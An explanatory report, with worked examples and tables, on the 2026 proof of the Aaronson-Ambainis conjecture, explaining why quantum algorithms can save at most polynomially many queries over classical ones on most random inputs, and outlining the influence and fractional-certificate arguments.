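# What the Aaronson-Ambainis proof means for quantum speedups on unstructured inputs

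## Queries, random inputs and the kinds of speedup

On 6 November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that it had proved the conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers open since 2008, with an Anthropic AI model. The result implies that, for a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, a classical (ordinary) computer can estimate a quantum computer's answer on most strings with at most polynomially more reads of the string. A quantum computer can therefore save exponentially many reads on such questions only when the strings have some rare pattern it can exploit.

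The conjecture is named after the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009), they wanted a theorem to explain a pattern in fifteen years of research on quantum algorithms: the very large speedups all came from problems whose inputs have some strong regularity, such as a sequence of numbers that repeats. Few specialists expected the conjecture to be false. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes the speedups now excluded as ones that "most of us didn't believe would exist anyway".

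### Counting queries

Researchers in this area measure an algorithm by how often it reads its input. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, suggests picturing the input as a row of closed boxes, each with a 0 or a 1 inside. A classical query opens one box. The algorithm may use what it has already found to choose the next box, and its arithmetic, memory use and planning are not counted. The query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of queries that lets some algorithm of a given kind solve it even on the worst input. Counting only queries is useful because, as Ye (2026) points out in *Separations Between Randomized and Exact Quantum Query Complexity for Boolean Functions*, one can then prove unconditionally both that some number of queries is enough and that fewer are not.

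A quantum query can act on many boxes at once. The quantum computer holds a superposition of positions in the row, in which each position has a number called its amplitude. The query changes these amplitudes according to what is in the boxes. The algorithm ends with a measurement, which yields a single outcome. The probability of each outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. If the algorithm spread a query over the whole row and then measured immediately, it would reveal the contents of one box, picked at random, which a classical computer can do too. Any gain has to come from interference. Between queries, the algorithm recombines the amplitudes so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and those to right answers add up. This is why Aaronson keeps a reminder at the top of his blog that quantum computers don't solve hard problems by trying all the solutions in parallel.

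The smallest example comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Two boxes each hold a bit, and the task is to decide whether the bits differ. A classical algorithm must open both boxes, because after it opens one, the answer still depends on the other. A quantum algorithm needs one query. It starts with amplitude 1/√2 on each of the two positions, and the query flips the sign of a position's amplitude if the box there holds a 1. (A standard query adds the box's bit to a spare bit. If the algorithm first puts the spare bit into a superposition of 0 and 1 with opposite signs, the addition becomes a sign flip.) The algorithm then combines the two positions' amplitudes. Their sum, divided by √2, becomes the amplitude of the outcome "same", and their difference, divided by √2, becomes the amplitude of the outcome "different".

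| Contents of the boxes | Signs after the query | Amplitude of "same" | Amplitude of "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +, + | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | +, − | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | −, + | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | −, − | −1 | 0 |

Squaring removes the minus signs, so the measurement gives the right answer with certainty. It doesn't reveal what either box holds, since the rows for 0, 0 and 1, 1 lead to the same outcome. The query extracts one bit of information about the pair rather than about a single box.

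The comparison depends on using the same definition of a query for both algorithms. The computer scientist Cristian Calude has claimed that a classical algorithm can also solve the problem with one query. Aaronson replies in *Three updates* that Calude gets this result by changing the query model.

In *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* (1998), Beals, Buhrman and colleagues worked out how many queries a quantum algorithm needs to answer several basic questions about a row of N boxes. A quantum algorithm can find whether the number of 1s is odd (the parity of the string) with N/2 queries, by applying Deutsch's method to the boxes in pairs and combining the results. Beals and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm does better. To find whether any box holds a 1, an algorithm published by Lov Grover in 1996 needs a number of quantum queries proportional to √N, which is also the best possible,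 while a classical algorithm needs a number proportional to N. Finding whether most of the boxes hold a 1 takes a number of queries proportional to N for quantum and classical algorithms alike. Even reading the entire row takes about half as many queries as it does classically, since Wim van Dam showed that roughly N/2 + √N quantum queries reveal all the bits with good probability.

### Growth rates

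Savings of a factor of two or a square root are modest by the standards of this field, which classifies savings by how the classical query count grows with the quantum query count T. A saving is polynomial if the classical count never exceeds some fixed power of T, such as T² or T⁶, and superpolynomial if it outgrows every fixed power. The most familiar superpolynomial savings are exponential, where the classical count grows like 2^T, but there are growth rates in between.

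| Quantum queries, T | T² | T⁶ | 2^T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 million | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 15.6 billion | about 1.1 million billion |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 trillion | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At T = 10 the sixth power is far larger than the exponential, but from T = 30 onward the exponential is larger. "Polynomially more" therefore describes growth, and a sixth power can still be too many reads to be practical. A theorem that rules out superpolynomial savings still allows a polynomial saving large enough to be useful.

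### Kinds of problem

A decision problem asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether any box holds a 1. A search problem asks for any one of possibly many valid answers, such as the position of a box that holds a 1. A sampling problem asks for random outputs that follow a given probability distribution. The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem and its consequence for algorithms concern decision problems. For these problems, one number fully describes a quantum algorithm's behaviour on a given string. This number is its acceptance probability, the probability that it answers yes.

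Decision problems also differ in which inputs they allow. In a total problem, the algorithm must handle every string. In a promise problem, the input is guaranteed to belong to a particular set, and the algorithm may do anything on strings outside it.

An early promise problem, from Deutsch and Richard Jozsa, shows that the size of a quantum speedup can depend on whether the classical algorithm is allowed to err. The promise is that either all N boxes agree or exactly half of them hold a 1, and the task is to tell which. An extension of the two-box method does this with one quantum query. A classical algorithm that must never be wrong may have to open N/2 + 1 boxes, because the first N/2 could agree even if half of all the boxes hold a 1. But a classical algorithm that opens ten boxes at random, and answers "all agree" if those ten do, errs with probability at most 1/512, however large N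 is. The usual comparison on promise problems is therefore between quantum and randomised classical algorithms, with both allowed to err with probability up to one third on each legal input.

### Two results from the 1990s

For some promise problems, the quantum speedup is exponential even over randomised classical algorithms. Daniel Simon found one in which the boxes encode a function with a hidden repetition, and Peter Shor's factoring algorithm is built on another. In Simon's problem, the number of quantum queries grows like a power of log N, while every randomised classical algorithm needs a number that grows like a power of N.

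For total decision problems, the quantum speedup in queries is at most polynomial. Beals and colleagues proved that if a quantum algorithm solves such a problem with T queries, erring with probability at most one third, then a classical algorithm solves it with at most 4,096·T⁶ queries and never errs.

The proof depends on how easily changes to the input change the answer. A string may have separate groups of boxes such that flipping every bit in any one group changes the answer. Let b be the largest number of such groups that any string has. For the question of whether any box holds a 1, b is N, because each single box is a group on the all-zero string. A quantum algorithm must detect a change to any group, and Beals and colleagues showed that this takes at least √(b/16) queries, so b is at most 16T² if the algorithm makes T queries.

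The classical algorithm uses certificates, which are sets of boxes whose contents alone settle the answer. Every string has a certificate of at most b² boxes. In each round, the algorithm picks a certificate for "yes" that fits everything it has read so far and opens the boxes in it. If the contents match the certificate, it answers yes. If no certificate for "yes" fits any more, it answers no. Otherwise it starts another round. After b rounds, all the strings that remain possible have the same answer, so the algorithm needs at most b rounds of b² queries, or b³ in total. Since b is at most 16T², that is at most 4,096·T⁶ queries.

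Each step of this argument changes some bits of the input and then uses the answer on the changed string. That answer always exists in a total problem, but under a promise the changed string may not be an allowed input, and then the step fails because no answer is defined. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the quantum speedup for Simon's problem, which relies on a promise.

Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem*, lowered the sixth power to a fourth, using a theorem that Hao Huang had proved the year before. The fourth power matches the largest known gap between quantum and error-free classical algorithms, up to logarithmic factors. In October 2026 OpenAI published a construction, on which Ye builds, with a nearly fourth-power gap against randomised classical algorithms as well. The largest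 possible quantum speedup for total problems is therefore now known almost exactly.

Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems* presents the fourth-power result as one about "unstructured" problems, meaning total ones. In this report, an unstructured input is a uniformly random string, with each bit set by a fair coin, and a structured input satisfies a promise that only a tiny fraction of strings meet. For example, of the 2^1000 strings of a thousand bits, fewer than 2^501 repeat with a period of 500 or less.

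### Right on most strings

The results of the 1990s don't settle what happens when there is no promise on the input but the algorithm only has to be right on most strings. They leave open whether the quantum saving is then polynomial, as it is for total problems, or can be exponential.

Some problems become trivial when an algorithm only has to be right on most inputs. Deciding whether any box holds a 1 takes N classical reads in the worst case, but on a random string an algorithm can answer yes without opening a box and almost never be wrong. Grover's algorithm therefore offers no meaningful speedup for this problem on random strings. Parity stays hard, because a classical algorithm that leaves even one box closed is right on exactly half of all strings.

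The theorem of Beals and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it requires a quantum algorithm with a clear answer on every string. An algorithm that works on most strings may accept the others with probability one half, so it doesn't solve any total problem. Aaronson and Ambainis therefore state the question in terms of the acceptance probability. The conjecture, which they call folklore, is that for any quantum algorithm that makes T queries, a classical algorithm can estimate the acceptance probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the strings, using a number of queries polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson recalls working on the problem around 1999, prompted by a paper of Lance Fortnow and John Rogers.

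Aaronson and Ambainis explain that an exponential quantum speedup is still possible when most strings satisfy the promise, if the algorithm must be correct on every legal input. Suppose the legal inputs are the strings that fit Simon's problem, together with all strings that differ from every one of those in at least a tenth of their positions, and the task is to tell the two kinds apart. Nearly every string is then legal. A quantum algorithm can do this with a number of queries proportional to log N, while a randomised classical algorithm needs at least about √(N/log N). But a classical algorithm that makes no queries and always answers "does not fit" is right on all but a minuscule fraction of the inputs, so the exponential saving depends entirely on strings that a random draw would essentially never produce.

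The mild-promise version does hold if the classical algorithm may fail on a few inputs. It concerns problems where a fixed share of all strings satisfies the promise (the legal strings) and a quantum algorithm needs few queries. Aaronson and Ambainis proved that asking whether a classical algorithm can solve such problems with few queries on most legal strings is equivalent to their question about acceptance probabilities. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) answered yes to both questions. Four days later, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gave a shorter proof that uses the promise version. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) notes that the total problems of 1998 are the limiting case in which every string is legal.

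### Queries and running time

All of this concerns reads, and Swayne points out that a bound on reads does not bound total computing time. For example, any computer has to read about N bits to factor an N-bit number, and a quantum computer saves essentially no reads. But according to Beals and colleagues, the remaining work takes roughly N² steps, times logarithmic factors, with Shor's algorithm, and a superpolynomial number of steps with the best known classical methods.

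The two measures also support different kinds of conclusion. A quantum algorithm that makes few queries and does little other work is fast, wherever the boxes come from. A proof that many queries are necessary applies more narrowly, because in practice a short program often computes the contents of the boxes, and an algorithm may be able to study that program instead of opening boxes one at a time. Nobody knows how to do this in a way that helps much in deciding whether any box holds a 1, but Beals and colleagues point out that proving no such method exists would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Query counts thus give proven gaps between quantum and classical algorithms in a restricted setting, whereas the case for a quantum advantage in factoring time rests on nobody having found a fast classical method.

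## How a classical algorithm imitates a quantum one on most random inputs

For a yes-or-no question, a classical algorithm only has to estimate the probability that the quantum algorithm accepts the given string. It doesn't need to track all the amplitudes in the quantum computer's memory, which may far outnumber the string's bits and which it couldn't track by reading only a few of those bits. After T quantum queries, the acceptance probability is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the string's bits, which greatly restricts how it can depend on the string.

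### From queries to polynomials

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the bits in the boxes. A polynomial in these bits is a sum of terms, each a fixed number times a product of some of the bits. Its degree is the largest number of different bits in any one term. Powers of a bit don't count, because x₁² equals x₁ when x₁ is 0 or 1. In its announcement of the proof, Physical Superintelligence compares a polynomial of degree d to a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most d switches adds its own amount, positive or negative, to the reading when all its switches are on.

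Beals and colleagues proved the link between queries and polynomials by following the amplitudes through a single query. Each configuration of the quantum computer's memory consists of a position i, a spare bit and some further workspace, and each configuration has an amplitude. Before the first query the amplitudes are the same for every string, so they are polynomials of degree 0. A query to position i adds xᵢ to the spare bit. If xᵢ is 0, nothing changes, and if xᵢ is 1, the configurations with spare bit 0 and spare bit 1 trade amplitudes. Call their amplitudes before the query α and β. Afterwards, the configuration with spare bit 0 has the amplitude

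(1 − xᵢ)·α + xᵢ·β.

The formula multiplies the old amplitudes by one input bit, so a query raises their degree by at most 1. Between queries, the algorithm only adds up fixed multiples of the amplitudes, which can't raise the degree. After T queries, every amplitude is therefore a polynomial of degree at most T, no matter how large the workspace or how complicated the steps between queries.

The probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude, which is the square of the amplitude's real part plus the square of its imaginary part. Both parts are polynomials of degree at most T, so the probability has degree at most 2T. The acceptance probability is the sum of these probabilities over all outcomes that count as "yes", so it also has degree at most 2T. Because it is a probability, its values on bit strings lie between 0 and 1.

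Deutsch's two-box algorithm shows how squaring an amplitude can double its degree. After one query, the amplitude for the outcome "different" is x₂ − x₁, which has degree 1. Its square, the probability of that outcome, is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which has degree 2 and equals 1 exactly when the bits differ.

The polynomial that gives the quantum algorithm's acceptance probability is defined on every string, including strings that break the promise. The 1998 proof for total problems fails under a promise because flipping bits can produce a string with no correct answer. That string still has an acceptance probability, so one can flip bits freely and average over all strings.

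### Variance and influence

The argument depends on two averages over a uniformly random string X. The variance of a polynomial p is the average of (p(X) − m)², where m is the mean of p over all strings. It measures how far p is from being constant, and it is at most 1/4 if the values of p lie between 0 and 1. The influence of bit i on p is the average of (p(X) − p(X′))², where X′ is X with bit i flipped.

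The announcement by Physical Superintelligence gives as an example a polynomial of degree 2 on four bits:

p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

A simple randomised algorithm has exactly this acceptance probability. With probability 0.1 it answers yes without reading anything. With probability 0.5 it reads bit 4 and answers yes if the bit is 1, and with probability 0.1 it does the same with bit 3. With probability 0.2 it reads bits 1 and 2 and answers yes if both are 1. With the remaining probability of 0.1 it answers no.

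Flipping bit 4 always changes p by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 3 always changes p by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping bit 1 changes p by 0.2 if bit 2 is 1 and not at all if bit 2 is 0, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. Bit 2 has the same influence by symmetry. The mean of p is 0.45 and its variance is 0.0725. The term with bit 4 contributes 0.0625 of that variance.

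In this example one bit clearly matters most. The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem guarantees that some bit always matters to a certain extent. Let p be a polynomial of degree at most d, where d is at least 1, with values between 0 and 1 on all bit strings and with a variance above zero. Turturean proved that some bit i then satisfies

influence of bit i ≥ c·Var(p)^(5/2)/d⁶ ≥ (Var(p)/d)⁷,

where c = 8√15/(125π⁴), or about 0.0025. The second bound is weaker than the first. Its exponent of 7 is there only to absorb the constant c, which it can do because the variance is at most 1/4. For the four-bit polynomial, the first bound guarantees a bit with influence at least 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ and the second one with at least 8 × 10⁻¹¹, while bit 4 has 0.25.

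The theorem is strong because its bound does not depend on N, the length of the string. Some bounds that do depend on N are easy to prove. For instance, Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that every function on N bits, of any degree, has a bit with influence at least Var/(2N²). For a string of a million bits, that minimum is close to zero, and a classical algorithm that relied on it might have to read the whole string.

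Two extreme cases show how the theorem can hold for all lengths at once. Consider an algorithm that opens one random box and answers yes if it finds a 1. Its acceptance probability is the fraction of 1s in the string. Each bit has an influence of only 1/N², but the variance is also small, 1/(4N), because nearly all long random strings are close to half 1s. Parity is the other extreme. Its variance is 1/4, the largest possible, and every bit has influence 1, but its degree is N. The theorem rules out polynomials that combine low degree, substantial variance and only negligible influences. The next section covers the hard part of the proof, which is showing why no such polynomial exists.

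### The read-and-fix algorithm

Aaronson and Ambainis showed how to turn influential bits into a classical algorithm. With the exponent 7, their argument yields the simulation theorem in an explicit form. For every quantum algorithm that makes T queries, and for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a deterministic classical algorithm that makes at most

(4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴·δ⁸)

queries and whose output is within ε of the quantum algorithm's acceptance probability on at least a fraction 1 − δ of all strings.

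The classical algorithm starts with the polynomial p for the acceptance probability and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the variance of the current polynomial. If it is at most ε²δ/2, output the polynomial's mean and stop.
2. Otherwise, read the bit with the largest influence.
3. Put the value of that bit into the polynomial, which leaves a polynomial in the unread bits, and return to step 1.

If the classical algorithm reaches the query limit without stopping, it outputs an arbitrary answer. Only step 2 reads the input. The description of the quantum algorithm determines p, so computing the means, variances and influences requires no queries, though it may take a very long time. Fixing a bit can't raise the polynomial's degree or push its values outside the range from 0 to 1, so the current polynomial always meets the conditions of the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem. It therefore has an influential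 bit to read as long as its variance is too large for the classical algorithm to stop.

For the four-bit polynomial with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the algorithm stops once the variance is at most 0.01. The variance starts at 0.0725, so the algorithm reads bit 4. If the bit is 1, the polynomial becomes 0.6 + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, with mean 0.7. If it is 0, the polynomial becomes 0.1 + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, with mean 0.2. The variance is 0.01 in both cases, so the algorithm stops after one read. Its output is exact on 6 of the 16 strings, off by 0.1 on 8 and off by 0.2 on the other 2, so the error never exceeds the allowed 0.2.

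### Why the algorithm stops

Aaronson and Ambainis prove this by tracking the total influence, which is the sum of the influences of all unread bits. They don't track the variance because reading an influential bit doesn't always lower it. For parity, every bit has the largest possible influence, so the total influence starts at N and falls by 1 with each read, but the variance stays at 1/4 until the algorithm has read the last bit.

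The total influence of a polynomial p of degree d with values between 0 and 1 is at most d. The proof starts by replacing each bit xᵢ with yᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ, which turns 0 into +1 and 1 into −1, and replacing p with q = 1 − 2p. Then q is a weighted sum of products, each containing at most d different y's. The average of q² over all strings equals the sum of the squared weights, because two different products multiplied together average to zero. This sum is at most 1 because q lies between −1 and 1.

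Flipping bit i reverses the sign of exactly those products that contain yᵢ. It follows that the influence of bit i is the sum of the squared weights of these products. The total influence counts each squared weight once for every bit in its product, so at most d times, and the total can't exceed d. For the four-bit polynomial,

q = 0.1 + 0.1y₁ + 0.1y₂ + 0.1y₃ + 0.5y₄ − 0.1y₁y₂.

Bit 1 appears in two products, with weights 0.1 and −0.1, and the squares add up to the influence of 0.02 found above.

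The squares in the definition of influence make this calculation short. An earlier version of Aaronson and Ambainis's paper used the average size of the change instead of its average square. Arturs Bačkurs found an error in that proof, and Aaronson and Ambainis fixed it by switching to squares. Bačkurs and Mohammad Bavarian later proved that the unsquared influences sum to at most order d³ log d, which showed that the original approach could also work.

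Each time the algorithm reads a bit, the expected total influence of the unread bits falls by exactly the influence of that bit. The influence of an unread bit k is an average over all strings that match what the algorithm has read so far. Half of those strings have a 0 at bit i and half have a 1, so the influence of bit k before the algorithm reads bit i is the mean of its two possible values afterward. The expected influence of every other unread bit therefore stays the same, and the influence of bit i drops out of the total.

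The fall holds only on average. With a stricter target, the algorithm would go on to read bit 1 of the four-bit polynomial after bit 4:

| What the algorithm has read | Variance | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0725 | 0.30 |
| bit 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| bit 4, then bit 1, which is 0 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| bit 4, then bit 1, which is 1 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

If bit 1 is 1, bit 2 matters more than before, the variance rises, and the total influence stays at 0.05. If bit 1 is 0, bit 2 no longer matters and the total influence drops to 0.01. The average over the two cases is 0.03, a drop of 0.02, which equals bit 1's influence.

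What remains is bookkeeping. The polynomial for a T-query quantum algorithm has degree at most 2T, so the total influence starts at no more than 2T. While the algorithm is running, the variance exceeds ε²δ/2, and the theorem guarantees a bit whose influence exceeds

w = (ε²δ/(4T))⁷.

Each read thus lowers the expected total by at least w. The total can't become negative, so the average number of reads is at most 2T/w.

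On some strings the algorithm may take far longer than average. Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, limits how often this happens. Setting k = 2/δ shows that at most a fraction δ/2 of the strings need more than 4T/(δw) reads. Substituting the value of w gives the theorem's query limit, (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸). For the four-bit polynomial, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is about 10¹⁷ reads, although one read is enough.

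### How accurate the estimate is

When the algorithm stops, it outputs the mean of a polynomial whose variance is at most ε²δ/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, a function differs from its mean by more than ε on at most a fraction Var/ε² of its inputs, which here is at most δ/2. The algorithm can fail by running out of queries or by stopping on a string where the mean is off by more than ε. Each happens on at most a fraction δ/2 of the strings, so the algorithm fails on at most a fraction δ of them.

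In the four-bit example, Chebyshev's inequality allows an error above 0.2 on up to a quarter of the strings, but no string has an error that large. The inequality must hold even for the worst polynomial with a given variance, and most polynomials have fewer large errors than it allows.

Girish and colleagues state the result with one parameter instead of two, requiring the average error over all strings to be at most ε. The two versions are interchangeable up to polynomial factors. If the average error is at most εδ, then by Markov's inequality the error exceeds ε on at most a fraction δ of the strings. Conversely, if an estimate always lies between 0 and 1 and is within ε on all but a fraction δ of the strings, its average error is at most ε + δ.

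An estimate of the acceptance probability is also enough to answer the original yes-or-no question on most strings. Suppose a quantum algorithm answers correctly with probability at least two thirds on 99 percent of all strings. The classical algorithm estimates the acceptance probability to within 0.1 on 99 percent of all strings and answers yes if its estimate is at least one half. When both algorithms succeed on a string, the estimate is above 0.56 if the right answer is yes and below 0.44 if it is no. Each algorithm fails on at most 1 percent of strings, so the classical answer is right on at least 98 percent.

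Before the theorem, Aaronson and Ambainis had derived a much weaker imitation from a 2006 result of Irit Dinur, Ehud Friedgut and colleagues, who showed that a bounded polynomial of degree d is close to one that depends on only about 2^O(d) of the bits, where O(d) stands for some constant times d. A classical algorithm can read all of these bits at once, without using one to choose the next, but the number it reads grows exponentially with T. This already meant that a fixed number of quantum queries could never save more than a fixed factor on random strings, whereas on some promise problems it replaces a number of classical queries that grows like a power of N. An exponential saving for growing T remained possible until the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem replaced the exponential with a power of T.

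### Why the inputs have to be random

Randomness enters the proof at two points. One is the accuracy of the final estimate, since a small variance means that a polynomial is nearly constant on most strings, but not necessarily all. For example, in the variant of Simon's problem from the previous section, the quantum algorithm's acceptance probability is close to 0 on almost every string, so the variance is practically zero. The classical algorithm therefore stops before its first read and outputs a number near 0, which is wrong for every string with the hidden repetition. If half the strings drawn had the repetition, the variance would be large, but the theorem doesn't cover inputs drawn that way.

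The other point is the effect of a read on the total influence, where the calculation assumes that the next bit is a fair coin toss whatever the earlier bits were. An adversary who knew the reading order and could choose the string might always set the bits to values that keep the total influence high. In the table above, that adversary would set bit 1 to 1.

Girish and colleagues point out that the argument also works if each bit is independently 1 with some fixed probability other than one half, because reading some of the bits leaves the others independent and with the same bias. Random strings with a fixed number of 1s are harder to handle, because each 1 the algorithm reads makes the unread bits less likely to be 1. But before anyone had proved the conjecture, Girish and colleagues showed that its versions for fair bits, biased bits and strings with a fixed share of 1s are equivalent.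 Turturean's theorem for fair bits therefore also gives a classical imitation that uses polynomially many queries for the other two kinds of input.

### Why the answer has to be yes or no

The polynomial method applies to any outcome of a quantum algorithm, not just "yes". If an algorithm chooses among three answers, each answer's probability is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. A classical algorithm can estimate each probability in turn, then pick an answer at random according to the estimates.

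This method fails when the number of possible answers is huge. Suppose the output is a 100-bit string, many such strings are valid, and the quantum algorithm produces each one with probability at most 2⁻⁵⁰. Each probability is still a low-degree polynomial, but its variance is so small that, for any ordinary ε and δ, the classical algorithm stops at once and outputs a number close to 0. That estimate is within ε of the true probability for every string, valid or not, so it doesn't help find a valid one. Telling the strings apart would require an ε below 2⁻⁵⁰, and since the query limit grows like 1/ε¹⁴, it would then exceed 2⁷⁰⁰.

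Estimating each of the 100 output bits separately doesn't help either. Each bit is a yes-or-no output, so the classical algorithm can estimate how often it is 1. But when there are many valid answers, every bit may be 1 about half the time, and a string of 100 independent coin tosses will usually not be valid. Valid answers differ from the rest in how their bits combine, which can't be determined from the separate probabilities. A cleverer classical method can't solve this problem in general because, as Blanc and colleagues note, the simulation theorem's natural counterpart for search problems is false.

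## The proof and the checks on it

The read-and-fix algorithm must keep finding an influential bit while the variance is large. Aaronson proposed in a 2008 lecture that such a bit always exists, but he and Ambainis couldn't prove it.

### Why the conjecture resisted proof

The conjecture was already known to hold for polynomials that take only the values 0 and 1. In 2005 Ryan O'Donnell, Michael Saks and colleagues proved that if a classical algorithm computes a yes-or-no function with at most D queries on every string, some bit has influence at least 4·Var/D. The smallest such D is at most a fixed power of the function's degree, so the conjecture follows in this case.

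Acceptance probabilities usually lie strictly between 0 and 1, and rounding them to 0 or 1 can destroy the low degree. For example, the fraction of 1s in a long string of N bits has degree 1 and a very small variance. If N is odd, rounding this fraction gives the majority function, which has the largest possible variance. But Turturean shows that no bit has an influence above 1/√N on the majority, so no bit is influential when N is large.

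For general polynomials, the best earlier bounds were exponential in the degree d. In 2006, Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell proved that some bit has influence at least Var³/2^O(d). An explicit bound by Andreas Defant, Mieczysław Mastyło and Antonio Pérez guarantees influence that shrinks like 1/(d⁴e^(4d)). Going from degree 10 to degree 20 divides that guarantee by nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ and Turturean's by 64.

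Other researchers proved special cases. Ashley Montanaro proved the conjecture in 2012 for certain polynomials whose coefficients all have the same size. Nikhil Bansal, Makrand Sinha and Ronald de Wolf proved a version in 2022 for a class of polynomials that satisfy a stricter condition than having bounded values. In August 2026, two groups proved the conjecture's consequence for quantum algorithms that make their queries in a few parallel rounds. According to Aaronson, some graduate students and experts in Fourier analysis built their whole research programmes around the conjecture, including some who barely cared about quantum computing.

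In November 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a full proof. They fixed a random selection of the bits to weaken the polynomial's high-degree part, then looked for a small group of bits that could strongly bias the remaining polynomial. Repeating these steps was supposed to make the polynomial nearly constant after a limited number of rounds. Aaronson worked through the 19 pages, taking some standard facts on trust, and wrote "It's great!" Paata Ivanisvili then found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, and Keller and Klein withdrew the paper.

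### Certificates with fractional weights

The successful proof follows a plan that Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proposed in 2023. Beals and colleagues' 1998 proof used certificates, which are sets of input bits whose values determine the function's output. The new proof refines these into fractional certificates. A fractional certificate at a string x gives each bit a non-negative weight, chosen so that flipping any set of bits in x changes the function's value by at most the total weight of that set. Its size is the sum of all the weights.

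For the earlier polynomial p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 form a fractional certificate at the string 0000, with a total weight of 0.8. Flipping bit 1 or bit 2 alone doesn't change p there, but flipping both adds 0.2, so the two bits can split a weight of 0.2 between them. At 1111, flipping either bit lowers p by 0.2, so each needs a weight of 0.2 and the total rises to 1.

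Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David proved that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 has a fractional certificate of total weight at most (π²/4)d², or about 2.5d², at every string. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the string.

A simple case shows where the d² comes from. Suppose a string has some non-overlapping groups of bits, each of which would raise p if flipped. If each group is flipped independently with probability s, the expected value of p is a polynomial in s of degree at most d, and it stays between 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 1. A classical inequality of Andrey Markov limits the slope of such a polynomial to at most d². The slope at s = 0 is the sum of the increases from flipping each group alone, so this sum is at most d². The full proof also allows overlapping groups, and then uses linear programming duality to turn the limit on groups into weights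 on single bits.

Blanc and colleagues point out that only this step uses the degree. The rest of the proof works for any function with small fractional certificates.

### Cutting the polynomial at a threshold

The next step turns p into a yes-or-no function, but tracks the certificates instead of the degree. The new function answers yes on the strings where p is above a chosen threshold t. A fractional certificate for a yes-or-no function must give a total weight of at least 1 to every set of bits that changes the answer when flipped.

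Dividing the old weights at x by the distance between p(x) and the threshold t achieves this. A set of flips that changes the answer moves p across t, so it changes p by at least that distance. The set's old weight was therefore at least that distance, so its new weight is at least 1.

The drawback is that certificates need a large total weight where p is close to t. If p is the fraction of 1s in 10,001 bits, a weight of 1/10,001 on each bit gives a certificate of total weight 1 at every string. After p is cut at t = 1/2, a string at the average distance from the threshold, about 0.004, has a certificate of total weight 250. The strings closest to the threshold have certificates of total weight 20,002.

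### The certificate-influence inequality

The new ingredient is an inequality that tolerates a few very expensive certificates. Take any yes-or-no function that isn't constant, with a fractional certificate at every string. Let A be the average over all strings of 1/cost, counting 0 for every string with the answer no. Let B be the same average with yes and no exchanged. Then some bit has an influence of at least

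4·A·B.

A large certificate adds almost nothing to these averages, so strings near the threshold have little effect. The 2005 theorem of O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues implies, up to polynomial factors, a weaker inequality that uses the maximum certificate size instead of an average. That inequality doesn't help here, because a single string near the threshold can make the maximum enormous.

Turturean checks the inequality on the two-bit AND function, which answers yes only when both bits are 1:

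| String | Answer | Weights on bits 1 and 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | yes | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 01 | no | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 10 | no | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | no | ½, ½ | 1 |

On input 11, flipping either bit changes the answer, so each bit needs a weight of 1. On input 00, only flipping both bits changes the answer, so they can share a weight of 1. A is ¼ · ½ = 1/8 and B is ¾ · 1 = 3/4, which makes the bound 4 · 1/8 · 3/4 = 3/8. The true influence of each bit is 1/2, because flipping it changes the answer exactly when the other bit is 1. The inequality is therefore 3/8 ≤ 1/2. For a function that copies one bit, the two sides are equal.

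A conjecture by Lovett and Zhang would imply that an influential bit exists whenever one of the two answers has small certificates. Turturean gives a counterexample, as do Blanc and colleagues. Suppose 10,240 bits are divided into 1,024 groups of ten, and the answer is yes if some group contains only 1s. Whenever the answer is yes, an all-1 group is a certificate of size 10. Yet no bit has an influence above 1/512, because a bit matters only if the other nine in its group are all 1. The new inequality is consistent with this example because certificates for the answer no have size at least 1,024, one unit for each group, since flipping all the 0s in any group would change the answer to yes.

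### Back to the polynomial

Let K be the largest cost of p's own certificates, and let σ be the average distance of p from its mean. After the cut, the certificate at x has cost at most K/|p(x) − t|, so 1/cost is at least |p(x) − t|/K. If t is within σ/4 of the mean, the average amount by which p exceeds t and the average amount by which it falls short are both at least σ/4. A and B are then both at least σ/(4K), so some bit has an influence of at least σ²/(4K²) on the yes-or-no function.

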